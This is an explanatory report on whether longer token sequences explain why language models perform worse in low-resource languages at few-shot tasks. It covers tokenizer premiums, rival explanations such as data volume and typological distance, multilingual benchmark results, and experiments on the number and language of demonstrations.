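# Why language models do worse in some languages at few-shot tasks, and whether longer token sequences are the cause

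## Tokens, few-shot prompts and the possible causes of the gap

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, much of it English, and it can then answer questions, translate and classify text in many languages. The survey *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) reports that models generally do worse in low-resource languages, meaning those with little training text, and in languages whose structure is unlike that of the dominant training languages.

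Language models process text as tokens, which are often pieces of words, and the same sentence usually takes more tokens in a low-resource language than in English. Longer token sequences are therefore a plausible cause of the lower scores. But languages with longer sequences also tend to have little training text and grammars far from English, so a simple comparison between languages cannot show which of these is responsible.

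### In-context learning

Much of the evidence comes from tests in which the model sees a few worked examples before the question. A short prompt of this kind might read:

> Review: The soup was cold. Rating: bad
> Review: Friendly staff, quick service. Rating: good
> Review: We will certainly come back. Rating:

A capable model continues with "good". Nobody has trained it for this task, and its weights (the numbers adjusted during training) do not change. The two completed lines are enough to show it the task and the allowed answers. Researchers call this in-context learning, or few-shot prompting. Each completed line is a demonstration, and a prompt with no demonstrations is a zero-shot prompt.

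The demonstrations, the question and the answer must all fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can process at once. When a language needs more tokens than English for the same text, each demonstration adds to the difference. If a demonstration takes 100 tokens in English and 200 in the other language, five of them make the prompt 500 tokens longer, not counting the question.

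### How a tokenizer cuts text

A tokenizer is the fixed procedure that cuts text into tokens, and developers build it before they train the model. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding or a close variant. This method starts with a vocabulary of single characters. It then repeatedly finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a sample of text and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

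Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, work through the string "she_shakes_shoes", where the underscore stands for a space. It begins as 16 tokens, one per character. The pair "s" and "h" occurs three times, more than any other, so the first merge creates "sh" and leaves 13 tokens. Joining the underscore to "sh" then leaves 11, and joining "e" to "s" leaves nine. The merging stops there because no pair now occurs twice. Real tokenizers are built by repeating this procedure on far more text, so common words become single tokens while rare words stay split into several. Current vocabularies hold roughly 100,000 to 260,000 tokens.

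Since frequency decides every merge, a language that is scarce in the sample gets few merges of its own. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, tested this by building tokenizers from 48 million bytes of European Parliament proceedings in French and English, varying only the French share. With no French in the sample, French text took about 1.82 times as many tokens as the same text in English. With 25% French, the ratio was 1.17. Raising the French share from 25% to 75% reduced the French token count by only another 2.3% and increased the English count by 3.8%. Being nearly absent from the sample therefore seems to lengthen a language's token sequences much more than being in the minority does.

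The writing system also affects the number of tokens, because many current tokenizers start from bytes, the eight-bit units in which computers store text, rather than from characters. Under UTF-8, the standard encoding on the web, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three. Devanagari, the script of Hindi, also takes three bytes per character, and it encodes many vowels as separate signs attached to a consonant, so what a reader sees as one unit can take six bytes or more. An English letter therefore starts as a single token, while a three-byte character needs two merges to become one. If the tokenizer's training sample has too little text in a script to produce those merges, the model receives characters split across several tokens.

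### Fertility, token premium and byte premium

Fertility is the number of tokens per word. The token premium is the number of tokens in a text divided by the number in the same text in English, and the byte premium is the same ratio for bytes.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT‑4o, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), gives one greeting in 20 languages, with its token count in each under the new tokenizer and an older one. Here are the versions in English and Telugu, a southern Indian language with its own script, whose characters take three bytes each in UTF-8. The character count treats vowel signs as separate characters.

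| | English | Telugu | Telugu ÷ English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 17 | 14 | 0.82 |
| Characters | 82 | 96 | 1.17 |
| Bytes | 82 | 248 | 3.02 (byte premium) |
| Tokens, GPT‑4o's tokenizer | 24 | 45 | 1.88 (token premium) |
| Tokens, older tokenizer | 27 | 159 | 5.89 (token premium) |
| Fertility, GPT‑4o's tokenizer | 1.41 | 3.21 | 2.28 |

One greeting is a small sample, but its figures are not unusual. Across 997 translated sentences, Churchill and Skiena found a Telugu premium of 1.96 on GPT‑4o's tokenizer and 8.44 on the one GPT‑3.5 and GPT‑4 used.

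The byte premium comes from *A Bit of a Problem* (Arnett, Chang and Bergen, 2024), which breaks it into two factors: how many bytes a character takes, and how many characters the language needs for the same content. Telugu averages 2.58 bytes per character in the greeting and uses 1.17 times as many characters, for a product of 3.02. The factors can offset each other, as in Chinese, where each character takes three bytes but a text needs far fewer characters. The byte premium is 5.10 for Burmese and 4.34 for Georgian, so a gigabyte of Georgian holds about as much content as 230 megabytes of English. A training set that seems large in bytes may therefore hold little content.

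A language's token premium can be larger or smaller than its byte premium, depending on how well the tokenizer's merges compress that language compared with English. The older tokenizer packed about three bytes of English into each token but only 1.6 bytes of Telugu, so Telugu's token premium was nearly twice its byte premium. GPT‑4o's tokenizer packs 3.4 bytes of English and 5.5 bytes of Telugu into each token, which offsets part of the byte premium.

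The bottom row of the table shows that Telugu's fertility is 2.28 times that of English, but the Telugu text has only 1.88 times as many tokens because Telugu uses fewer and longer words. Words are a poor unit for comparing languages because some languages express much more in a single word than others. Eastern Canadian Inuktitut, for example, has one word meaning "They wanted to catch a walrus". Studies that divide one language's fertility by another's will therefore overstate the excess tokens for languages that express a lot in each word, and understate it for languages that use many short words for the same content.

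### Premiums on current tokenizers

The most detailed recent figures for low-resource languages come from Somide (2026). *The African Language Tax* compared 20 African languages with English using 11 tokenizers, with 19 of the languages tested on a common set of professionally translated sentences. On GPT‑5's tokenizer, the median token count was 1.88 times that of English. Hausa had the lowest ratio, at 1.35, and N'Ko, a script for the Manding languages of West Africa, had the highest, at 8.92. The ratio was above 1 in all 209 combinations of language and tokenizer. Script made the largest difference. Languages in Latin letters averaged 1.76, while Amharic and Tigrinya, which use the Ethiopic script, averaged 7.08. Bambara in Latin letters had a ratio of 1.98, compared with 8.92 for N'Ko, which Somide treats as the same language in another script.

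These are ratios of fertilities, however. For Amharic, Somide reports 7.36, but Churchill and Skiena counted tokens in matched sentences and found 5.91 on GPT‑4o's tokenizer, which GPT‑5 shares. For Wolof, Somide's ratio appears to be too low, at 1.52 compared with 1.62 in Serval's count on news text. The broad pattern of low ratios for Latin-script languages and high ones for Ethiopic-script languages remains after the correction, but the exact multiples are too uncertain to rely on heavily.

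A language's premium depends on the tokenizer, and newer vocabularies have changed some premiums a great deal. Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, found that the token length of the same text can differ by up to 15 times between languages. Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, studied how such differences affect the price of using commercial models. Ratios of that size still occur. In Serval's measurements from September 2026, Khmer takes 14.32 times as many tokens as English on Mistral's tokenizer, but 2.43 times as many on that of Google's Gemma 3. Across 124 translations, the median premium lies between 1.69 and 2.15, depending on the tokenizer. Amharic's premium falls to 2.47 on Gemma 4, by Somide's measure. N'Ko's stays between 8.6 and 8.9 on ten of the 11 tokenizers, including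 those with the largest vocabularies, and falls to 5.96 only on that of Alibaba's Qwen 3. A larger vocabulary evidently doesn't reduce a script's premium unless some of the new tokens are for that script.

### What causes premiums when the data are equal

A shortage of training text for tokenizers does not fully explain why some languages need more tokens than others. For *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) built about 7,000 tokenizers, each for one of 97 languages, so no tokenizer had to divide its merges between languages. In the main comparison, every language had 300 megabytes of text and the same vocabulary size, but token counts for the same translated sentences still varied widely.

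The team then looked for the cause, starting with correlations. The best single predictor of a language's token count was the overlap between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to test it, which accounted for 24% of the variation. The team then rebuilt the tokenizers for seven languages with high counts, using text that matched an English sample sentence for sentence, but counts fell by only about 1%. This result doesn't support the idea that ill-matched text causes high token counts, though the test was limited because the measured overlap did not clearly rise.

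Changing vocabulary size narrowed the differences in token count between languages only when the size varied by language. Enlarging every vocabulary reduced token counts in all the languages but left the differences about as wide as before. When Arnett and colleagues instead estimated the vocabulary size each language would need to reach a common token count, and built tokenizers of those sizes, the variance between languages fell to about 15% of its earlier level.

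Spaces were another cause, because standard tokenizers don't merge text across them. A language that writes the same content as many short words therefore needs a minimum number of tokens, however large the vocabulary. Tokenizers that allowed merges across spaces produced shorter sequences and smaller differences between languages. The differences that remained after these changes correlated with the number of characters a language needs and the number of bytes each character takes.

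Arnett and colleagues trained no language models, so their results provide no evidence about scores. The results still matter for the larger question because part of the premium comes from spelling, spacing and encoding, and that part can vary while the amount of data stays the same. The effect of long sequences could therefore be separated from the effect of scarce data.

### Four routes from longer sequences to lower scores

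Longer sequences could do harm while someone is using a finished model, or earlier, while developers are training it.

The most obvious effect of longer token sequences is that fewer demonstrations fit in the context window. At Amharic's premium of 5.91, the space that holds twelve English demonstrations holds two Amharic ones. If a demonstration takes 200 tokens in English, it takes about 1,180 in Amharic. A window of 2,048 tokens, the size GPT‑3 had in 2020, then has room for only one Amharic demonstration, while a window of 128,000 tokens has room for about a hundred, far more than most few-shot tests use. Lack of space should therefore usually not cause the gap for short tasks on current models, though it could where each demonstration is a long document.

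A model may also use a long input less well than a short one, even when the whole input fits in the context window. More tokens lie between each demonstration and the final question, and the model has to pick out the relevant tokens from a larger number. If the answer must be in the same language, it will also take more tokens, so the model has more steps at which it can make an error.

Developers commonly set the size of a training run in tokens, so a model is trained on less content in a language that needs more tokens to express the same thing. A billion tokens in a language with a premium of 2 contain only as much content as half a billion tokens of English. Shani and colleagues treat this as one of the main ways in which tokenizers and encodings disadvantage languages. The argument is probably weakest for languages with the least available text. If developers already train on all the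 text they can find, a better tokenizer would save computing time without adding any text.

The remaining way tokenization could hurt performance is by cutting words in bad places. A tokenizer can cut "unrelated" into "un", "relat" and "ed", and "relatable" into "relat" and "able", so a model that has learned something about "relat" from one word can apply it to the other. In a language with few merges of its own, the fragments may recur without sharing a meaning. Byte tokens can be worse. Shani and colleagues note that two unrelated characters can share a token simply because their codes have a byte in common. This problem is only partly a matter of length, since a word can be cut well or badly into the same number of tokens. A study that records only token counts could therefore attribute the effect of bad cuts to length, or miss it.

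### Two rival explanations

The first rival explanation is the volume of training data. A language with few web pages makes up little of the sample used to build the tokenizer, so its token sequences are long. It also makes up little of the model's training text, so the model learns the language less well. Scores would then be lower in languages with longer sequences even if length did no harm. Somide names data volume as a strong confounder, meaning a common cause of both the long sequences and the low scores.

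Languages with less text tend to have longer token sequences, but the two are only loosely related. French is among the languages with the most text on the web, yet its premium on GPT‑5's tokenizer is still 1.36. Wolof has very little text, but its premium is a modest 1.62 because it uses Latin letters. Such languages are useful to researchers because the two explanations predict different scores for them.

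Typological distance, the other rival explanation, measures how much two languages differ in structure. The usual source is URIEL, a database that describes each language by a list of features, such as whether the verb comes before its object and which sounds the language has. A companion program, lang2vec, treats each list as a vector and converts the angle between two vectors into a distance from 0 to 1. URIEL has many gaps, which lang2vec can fill with guesses from related or neighbouring languages, so the distances for poorly documented languages are rough despite their decimal places.

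A language's distance from English could lower its scores by weakening cross-lingual transfer, the improvement in one language that comes from training on another. A multilingual model uses one set of weights for all its languages. If much of its ability in low-resource languages comes from English text, a language built very differently from English may gain less from that text.

Such languages also tend to have long token sequences. They often use other scripts and share few words or word-pieces with English, so few of the merges that shorten English text apply to them. Many build long words from prefixes and suffixes, and each combination is rare in the tokenizer's sample. This pattern also has exceptions, such as Chinese. Its structure is far from that of English, but Serval found that a Chinese text takes 0.95 to 1.40 times as many tokens as the English one.

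### The question as a causal one

A correlation between long sequences and low scores therefore does not show that length is the cause. Comparing Amharic with English cannot settle this, because the language, the task and the text the model learns from all change along with the number of tokens. A useful experiment would encode the same Amharic text in fewer tokens, keep everything else the same, and measure whether the model's score changes.

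An experimenter can vary sequence length in a finished model by changing how many tokens its input contains. This tests only the two routes that operate when the model is in use, and the model may meet token sequences unlike those in its training. Training the same model twice with different tokenizers can test all four routes, but the experimenter must decide what to hold fixed. If both models train on the same text, the comparison leaves out any harm that comes from fitting less text into a fixed number of tokens. If both train on the same number of tokens, the model with the more compact tokenizer sees more text, and that extra text counts as part of the benefit of shorter sequences. Here the amount of text is a mediator, a factor through which the cause acts, so holding it fixed would hide part of the effect. In a comparison between languages, the amount of text is mainly a confounder,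 and failing to hold it fixed would credit sequence length with an effect it may not have.

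## Benchmark comparisons: how large the gaps are

Researchers usually measure the gap between languages with a parallel benchmark, which asks the same questions in each language. If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly in English and 60% in Swahili, the gap is 20 percentage points, and harder questions in Swahili can't explain it.

### Early few-shot tests

*Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (Lin et al., 2021) introduced XGLM, an early multilingual model from Meta. Its largest version has 7.5 billion weights and was trained on text in 30 languages. On commonsense questions in several languages, it beat a GPT‑3 model of similar size by 7.4 points zero-shot and 9.4 points with four demonstrations. The mix of training languages evidently mattered a good deal.

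Shi and colleagues (2022) created the maths test MGSM by having translators put 250 grade-school problems into ten languages. Given six worked examples in the language of the question, Google's PaLM solved 62.4% of the problems in English, 56.8% in Spanish, 45.6% in Telugu and 35.2% in Swahili. BUFFET, by Asai and colleagues (2023), covered 15 tasks and 54 languages. It found that ChatGPT, given a few examples, often did worse than much smaller models fine-tuned (trained further) on the task itself.

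### The same exam in 29 languages

Many current tests derive from MMLU, an English exam of four-option questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with ten options. In *MMLU-ProX*, Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) translated 11,829 MMLU-Pro questions into 28 more languages and tested 36 models, mainly with five demonstrations and step-by-step reasoning. Here are the 5-shot scores of four models, in per cent.

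| Language | Resources | DeepSeek‑R1 | GPT‑4.1 | Qwen3 235B, reasoning mode | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | high | 79.5 | 79.8 | 80.7 | 65.7 |
| French | high | 81.3 | 75.7 | 80.6 | 62.1 |
| Chinese | high | 78.0 | 75.5 | 77.4 | 58.4 |
| Korean | middle | 76.7 | 75.4 | 78.3 | 54.5 |
| Hindi | middle | 77.5 | 74.5 | 78.7 | 55.4 |
| Telugu | low | 71.9 | 65.9 | 77.9 | 47.9 |
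| Swahili | low | 75.0 | 71.9 | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| Zulu | low | 67.3 | 65.0 | 46.4 | 33.6 |
| Yoruba | low | 57.0 | 53.4 | 49.3 | 31.6 |
| Wolof | low | 58.6 | 43.2 | 36.9 | 28.5 |

On the three stronger models, the high- and middle-resource languages all score within about five points of English, but Llama 3.3 loses ten or eleven points in Hindi and Korean. The low-resource languages vary far more. Swahili trails English by 4.5 points on DeepSeek‑R1, while Wolof trails by 21 points on the same model and by 44 on Qwen3. Xuan and colleagues report a gap of up to 24.3 points, which appears to be the difference between DeepSeek‑R1's best and worst languages, and other models have wider gaps.

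The resource labels are rough. The ranking behind them, based on a 2020 classification, puts Telugu below Wolof and Yoruba, yet all four models do much better in Telugu than in either.

GPT‑4o scored 51.3% in Telugu and 24.3% in Wolof on this 5-shot test, even though its tokenizer has a higher token premium for Telugu (1.96) than for Wolof (about 1.62). If longer sequences were the main cause of low scores, it should have done worse in Telugu. One pair of languages isn't conclusive, and GPT‑4o's results in this test have some oddities, but the difference is in the direction we would expect from the amount of training data in each language.

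Reasoning at length before answering narrowed some of the gaps. DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason this way, scored 79.5% in English, about the same as the standard model DeepSeek-V3 (79.6%). But it scored 58.6% in Wolof, against 47.3% for V3, and 57.0% in Yoruba, against 47.7%. A reasoning model writes many more tokens per question, so a longer sequence is not harmful in itself. The effect was less consistent in other models. Reasoning mode lowered the Yoruba score of the smaller Qwen3 32B from 25.7% to 18.8%.

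### African languages, by kind of task

An exam like MMLU tests knowledge and reasoning together, so it can't show whether the gap depends on the task. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 tasks in 64 African languages, using 22 datasets. On a smaller set of seven tasks, it compares English with the average of 14 African languages. The scores below are zero-shot, in per cent. In intent recognition, the model decides which of 40 requests, such as "freeze account", a sentence expresses. In natural language inference, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

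| Task | GPT‑4o, English | GPT‑4o, African | Gap | Gemma 2 27B, English | Gemma 2 27B, African | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent recognition, 40 choices | 86.2 | 78.4 | 7.8 | 84.0 | 31.4 | 52.6 |
| Natural language inference, 3 choices | 89.2 | 66.3 | 22.9 | 67.8 | 43.7 | 24.1 |
| MMLU questions, 4 choices | 88.0 | 63.1 | 24.9 | 75.6 | 40.8 | 34.8 |
| Grade-school maths, open answer | 88.8 | 57.3 | 31.5 | 85.6 | 30.6 | 55.0 |
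| Average of all seven tasks | 85.1 | 66.0 | 19.1 | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 |

GPT‑4o's gap is small when it only has to recognise what a sentence is about, and also when it sorts texts by topic (6.2 points). The gap is larger on tasks that require recalling facts, comparing two statements closely or working through several steps. GPT‑4o can evidently get the gist of text in these languages, but that isn't enough for the harder tasks.

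Gemma 2, an open model from Google, is 4.5 points behind GPT‑4o in English but 22.5 points behind in the African languages, so a model's English score poorly predicts its score in Hausa or Luganda. Gemma's low scores in the African languages may be partly due to the zero-shot format, since five demonstrations raised its score on intent recognition in those languages from 35.2% to 56.7%.

As in BUFFET, small fine-tuned models beat this generation of prompted models on tasks with training data, by about 11.5 points on average.

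Ojo and colleagues also compared each language's average score with how much text it has in a large web collection. Swahili, with about 2.4 gigabytes, had the highest scores among the African languages, and Wolof, with about five megabytes, had the lowest. Adebara, Toyin and colleagues (2025), in *Where Are We?*, also found a few African languages doing reasonably well and many lagging, which they attribute to sparse data. Wolof's token premium is modest, so data volume is the more natural explanation for its low scores. Amharic has little text, long token sequences and its own script, so the correlation can't show which of these explains its scores.

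### Scores of the newest models

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the gap has since shrunk on the most common tests. Anthropic's documentation page *Multilingual support* gives zero-shot results for current Claude models on Global MMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages. The table below shows how far each model's score in other languages falls below its English score, in per cent.

| Shortfall in | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
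|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Hindi | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Bengali | 4.6 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Swahili | 6.0 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Yoruba | 13.0 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 1.5 |

The gap has almost closed on the largest model, Fable 5.2, where even the Yoruba score is 98.5% of the English one. On the smallest, Haiku 5.5, the Yoruba score is still 13% below the English one. The change is recent. In 2025 the equivalent page, Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, listed Yoruba at 78.9% of English for Claude Opus 4 and 46.1% for Claude Haiku 3.5. By mid-2026 the best Yoruba figure Anthropic listed was still 80.3%.

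The rise from 80.3% to 98.5% within a few months probably overstates the models' improvement, because the test also changed. The older figures come from a different, professionally translated version of MMLU, and the newer ones come from Global MMLU with the models' reasoning effort set to maximum. The newer figures also exclude questions that a safety filter blocked or the model didn't answer, though never more than 1.7% of the total.

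The choice of languages matters more. The table covers 14 languages besides English, and Yoruba has the lowest scores. It omits Wolof, the language in which the 2025 models did worst, as well as Amharic and N'Ko, which have some of the largest token premiums.

### Questions from local exams

Translated versions of MMLU keep the subject matter of the English original. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) found in *Global MMLU* that 28% of the questions require culturally sensitive knowledge, and that 84.9% of those needing geographic knowledge concern North America or Europe. A question about American law translated into Yoruba partly tests whether the model can use in Yoruba a fact it learned in English, and it doesn't measure what the model knows about Nigeria.

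*Global MMLU* deals with this by labelling the culturally sensitive questions so that researchers can score them separately. The other remedy is to write the benchmark from local sources, as *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) notes. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) did this with exam questions in 44 languages. Its successor, *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), has more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages, from school exams to driving tests, each with an English translation by GPT‑5.5.

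The exams differ from country to country, so a score in Turkish can't fairly be compared with one in Ewe. The next table instead compares scores on the original questions with scores on their translations, for questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as those in mathematics or physics. The scores are zero-shot averages over all the languages, in per cent.

| Model | Original language | English translation | Difference |
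|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 75.5 | +5.6 |
| GPT‑5.5 | 78.7 | 76.0 | +2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 76.0 | +1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.9 | 72.1 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.7 | 66.8 | −10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5 | 53.8 | −16.3 |

The two Llama models, from 2024, do much better in English. The three leading commercial models do slightly better in the original languages, which is unexpected because a physics problem shouldn't be easier in Georgian than in English. Translation errors are a likely reason, since people did not fully check the translations. Questions about spelling or grammar can also stop making sense in English, and language and linguistics is the benchmark's largest subject, with 28,000 questions. The leading models' true average penalty for the original language may therefore be somewhat larger than the table shows.

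Of the context-free questions each model answered correctly in English, GPT‑5.5 missed 12.1% in the original language and Llama 3.1 8B missed 54.2%. An average over 91 languages hides the weakest ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest average of all the models, but across all question types it scored only 45.1% in Ewe and 46.3% in Ga, two languages of Ghana, compared with 92.2% in Gujarati and 90.5% in Nepali. Harder exams could explain part of that difference, but probably not all of it.

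Models remain weak on local knowledge in any language. Romanou and colleagues distinguish regional facts that English reference works record, such as major historical events, from those that mostly appear in local sources, such as folk customs and local cooking. In the original languages, the four commercial models scored an average of 14.5 points lower on the facts from local sources. On 13.6% of the questions about fixed regional facts, the tested models as a group did no better than chance in either language. The share was 34.2% for Ghana and 30.0% for Nigeria.

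Prompt length can't explain failures that persist in the English translation, where the token sequence is short. The models may not have been trained on the relevant facts. Some of the answer keys may also be wrong, since in Ghana about half of these questions drew significantly fewer correct answers than guessing would give.

### Translation errors

A bad translation can make a question harder or impossible to answer, and the wrong answers are then counted as the model's failures. This is most likely in low-resource languages, where translation software is weakest and reviewers are hardest to find. These errors would make the measured gap too large.

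Xuan and colleagues used a Claude model to translate MMLU-ProX, had other models check the output, and hired two professional translators for each of 15 languages to rate a sample of 280 questions. On a five-point scale, translation accuracy averaged 4.90 in Korean and 4.70 in Chinese but 4.14 in Wolof and 4.06 in Yoruba. The Yoruba law questions were rated so low that the team retranslated the whole subject. With ratings this high overall, translation errors can't explain a Wolof gap of 20 to 40 points, but they could easily add a few points to it. The ratings also cover only a sample of the questions, and 14 of the 29 languages had no expert review.

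### Instructions and answer extraction

The instructions and the question in a prompt can be in different languages. Romanou and colleagues wrote the instructions in English, so a model that follows English instructions best loses marks only for misreading the question or not knowing the answer. If the instructions were in Ewe, it could also lose marks for misunderstanding the task. The wording of a prompt also affects scores, so Ojo and colleagues tried up to five prompts per task and reported each model's best result. This keeps one badly worded prompt from lowering a model's score, but the reported scores are higher than an ordinary user should expect.

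The software must then find the answer in the model's reply. *INCLUDE-2.0* told models to put the letter of their choice inside a marked tag. The first scoring rule gave zero to any reply without a correct tag, even if it clearly stated the right letter. After reviewing the models' replies, the team added a more lenient rule that also accepts a bare letter or a phrase like "the answer is B".

Some scores in *MMLU-ProX* look like failures of this kind. InternLM3, a small Chinese model, scored 28.9% in Serbian and 0.0% in Czech. Guessing among ten options would give about 10%, so the model must have failed to produce answers that the software could read. GPT‑4o scored 59.9% in English and 70.4% in Vietnamese, which is hard to believe as a measure of ability. These oddities make the GPT‑4o comparison between Telugu and Wolof less certain, though the other models in the table rank the two languages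 in the same order.

Another scoring method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each option and picks the most probable one, instead of reading the model's reply. With this method, the tokenizer can affect the score directly. Suppose one option has four tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and another has a single token with a probability of 0.1. Multiplying the token probabilities gives about 0.06 for the first option and 0.1 for the second, so the second is picked. Averaging per token gives 0.5 and 0.1, so the first is picked. This problem will arise more often in languages whose words break into many tokens, which is partly why Romanou and colleagues avoided the method. In studies that use it, the scoring rule may account for part of any correlation between token counts and scores.

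### Correcting for guesses

A model that knows nothing still gets about 25% on a four-option test. Raw scores therefore understate how much less a model knows in its weaker languages. Suppose it knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest. Its expected score is

*p* = *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 4, which gives *k* = (*p* − 0.25) ÷ 0.75.

Take Gemma 2 27B's zero-shot scores on the MMLU questions in AfroBench, 75.6% in English and 40.8% in the African languages.

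- English: (0.756 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.675
- African languages: (0.408 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.211

The correction widens the gap from 34.8 points to 46.4. Gemma's score in the African languages is 54% of its English score before the correction and 31% after it.

The same correction for guessing changes the comparison between tasks. GPT‑4o's raw gap in AfroBench is 22.9 points on inference, 24.9 on the MMLU questions and 31.5 on maths. A guess is right one time in three on inference, one time in four on MMLU and almost never on maths, so the corrected gaps are 34.4, 33.2 and 31.5 points, and maths no longer has the largest. The gap on intent recognition, which has 40 choices, stays at about eight points. The formula is approximate because a model can often rule out an option or two, and a model that fails to give a readable answer scores below the guessing rate.

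Scores near the guessing rate can also exaggerate how much model size helps a language. Between the versions of Qwen3 with 4 billion and 32 billion weights, the 5-shot score in *MMLU-ProX* rose by 12.6 points in English and by 20.5 in Wolof, from 5.6% to 26.1%. Part of the Wolof gain must have come from producing readable answers, because the smaller model scored below the 10% that guessing gives. Romanou and colleagues tested several families of open models and found no reliable evidence that larger models have a smaller gap between English and the original language.

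On the 993 questions in Oromo, a language of Ethiopia, in *INCLUDE-2.0*, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 23.3%, and the small Gemma 3 4B had the highest score of any model, at 27.0%. Guessing on that many questions would usually give between 22% and 28%, so these scores don't show which model is better at Oromo. Either none of the models can handle the questions or the questions are faulty. Faulty questions are worth considering because Gemini also scored only 31.7% in Galician, which is closely related to Portuguese and should give it little trouble.

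### Scores near the ceiling

When scores are high, expressing them as percentages of the English score can make a real difference look small. Suppose a model scores 90% in English. If its Yoruba score is 98.5% of that, it scores 88.7% and makes about 13% more errors in Yoruba than in English. If its Yoruba score is only 87% of its English score, as Claude Haiku 5.5's is, it scores 78.3% and makes more than twice as many errors as in English.

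An easy test can also hide a gap. Once a model answers nearly every question correctly in English, its English score has little room to rise, so its scores in other languages catch up even if its English is still improving. The Global MMLU results therefore show only that the gap has nearly closed for questions of about that difficulty, in the languages on Anthropic's list. The same models might still do worse in Yoruba than in English on a harder exam.

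## Experiments on the number and language of demonstrations

A model may do worse in Swahili than in English because it knows less Swahili, or because it learns less from Swahili demonstrations. Suppose five demonstrations raise its English score from 60% to 70% and its Swahili score from 40% to 50%. The model is still 20 points worse in Swahili, but the demonstrations help equally in both languages. If they raised its Swahili score only to 42%, they would be helping less in Swahili, and the gap would widen to 28 points.

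To tell these cases apart, a study has to report the gain, which is the few-shot score minus the zero-shot score. If longer prompts hurt performance, the gain should be smaller in languages with high token premiums.

### Gains by task and model

Zhang, Gautam and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison of gains from demonstrations in *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning*, using models from 2023 and earlier. They tested XGLM, Llama 2, Llama 2-Chat, GPT‑3.5 and GPT‑4 on nine datasets in 56 languages. The prompts had English instructions and zero, two, four or eight demonstrations in the language of the question.

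Demonstrations generally helped when the model had to write something, such as a translation or an answer to a question about a passage. Results on classification were mixed. Many models gained a lot on AfriSenti, a test of sentiment in African-language tweets, but demonstrations made the same models much worse on tests of paraphrase and inference. Where demonstrations helped, two to four gave most of the benefit.

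Results varied widely between languages, which the averages don't show. On the paraphrase test, demonstrations slightly improved Llama 2's scores in Japanese and Korean and lowered them in the other languages, including French, German and Spanish, so neither scarce data nor long sequences explains the pattern.

In *MELABenchv1*, Micallef and Borg (2025) tested 55 models with up to 15 billion weights on Maltese and found a similar split between writing and classification. A single demonstration raised average scores on all the writing tasks but had mixed effects on classification. Whether a model had seen Maltese in training mattered most. Models with Maltese in their instruction tuning (further training on following instructions) had a more consistent lead when the prompt included a demonstration. Micallef and Borg infer that models sometimes need an example "to access their Maltese knowledge",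 which is different from learning Maltese from the prompt.

### How much of the gain is answer format

If a model learns a task from its demonstrations, wrong answers in them should lower its scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing the correct answers in four demonstrations with random ones. Classification scores hardly changed, but on questions about a passage, XGLM and Llama 2 lost 25 to 29 points and GPT‑4 lost 7 to 10.

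Much of the benefit chat models got from demonstrations came from showing them the format of the answer. Without demonstrations, they tended to open with phrases like "Sure! I can help you with that", which interfered with automatic scoring. When Zhang and colleagues added an instruction about the format, much of the advantage of demonstrations disappeared. With that instruction, GPT‑4 scored 79.3 on one question-answering test with correct demonstrations and 79.8 when the demonstrations had random answers.

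A large gain from demonstrations in a low-resource language may therefore only mean that the model's zero-shot replies were in the wrong form. This could partly explain why Gemma 2 gained so much from five demonstrations on intent recognition in African languages, a task in which the reply has to match one of a fixed set of labels.

### Demonstrations in other languages

Tu, Xue and Shi (2025), in *Blessing of Multilinguality*, kept the number of demonstrations at six and varied their language. They tested eight models on MGSM, a set of maths problems; XCOPA, a commonsense test; and XL-WiC, in which the model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The demonstrations were in English, in a mixture of high-resource languages, or in the language of the question. The MGSM demonstrations used the same problems in every condition and always gave the worked solutions in English,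 so only the language of the problems changed. The table shows the percentage of MGSM questions that each of two models solved.

| Language of the question | Llama 3.1 8B, English examples | Llama 3.1 8B, mixed | Llama 3.1 8B, same language | GPT‑3.5, English examples | GPT‑3.5, mixed | GPT‑3.5, same language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 52.4 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 39.6 | 54.4 | 57.2 |
| Swahili | 67.2 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 63.6 | 68.0 | 73.6 |
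| Telugu | 39.6 | 55.6 | 58.0 | 12.8 | 24.4 | 30.0 |
| Thai | 69.2 | 71.6 | 76.4 | 60.8 | 57.2 | 58.8 |

On average across the low-resource languages in each test, mixed demonstrations did better than English ones in 18 of 24 comparisons, and demonstrations in the language of the question did better than mixed ones in 22 of 24.

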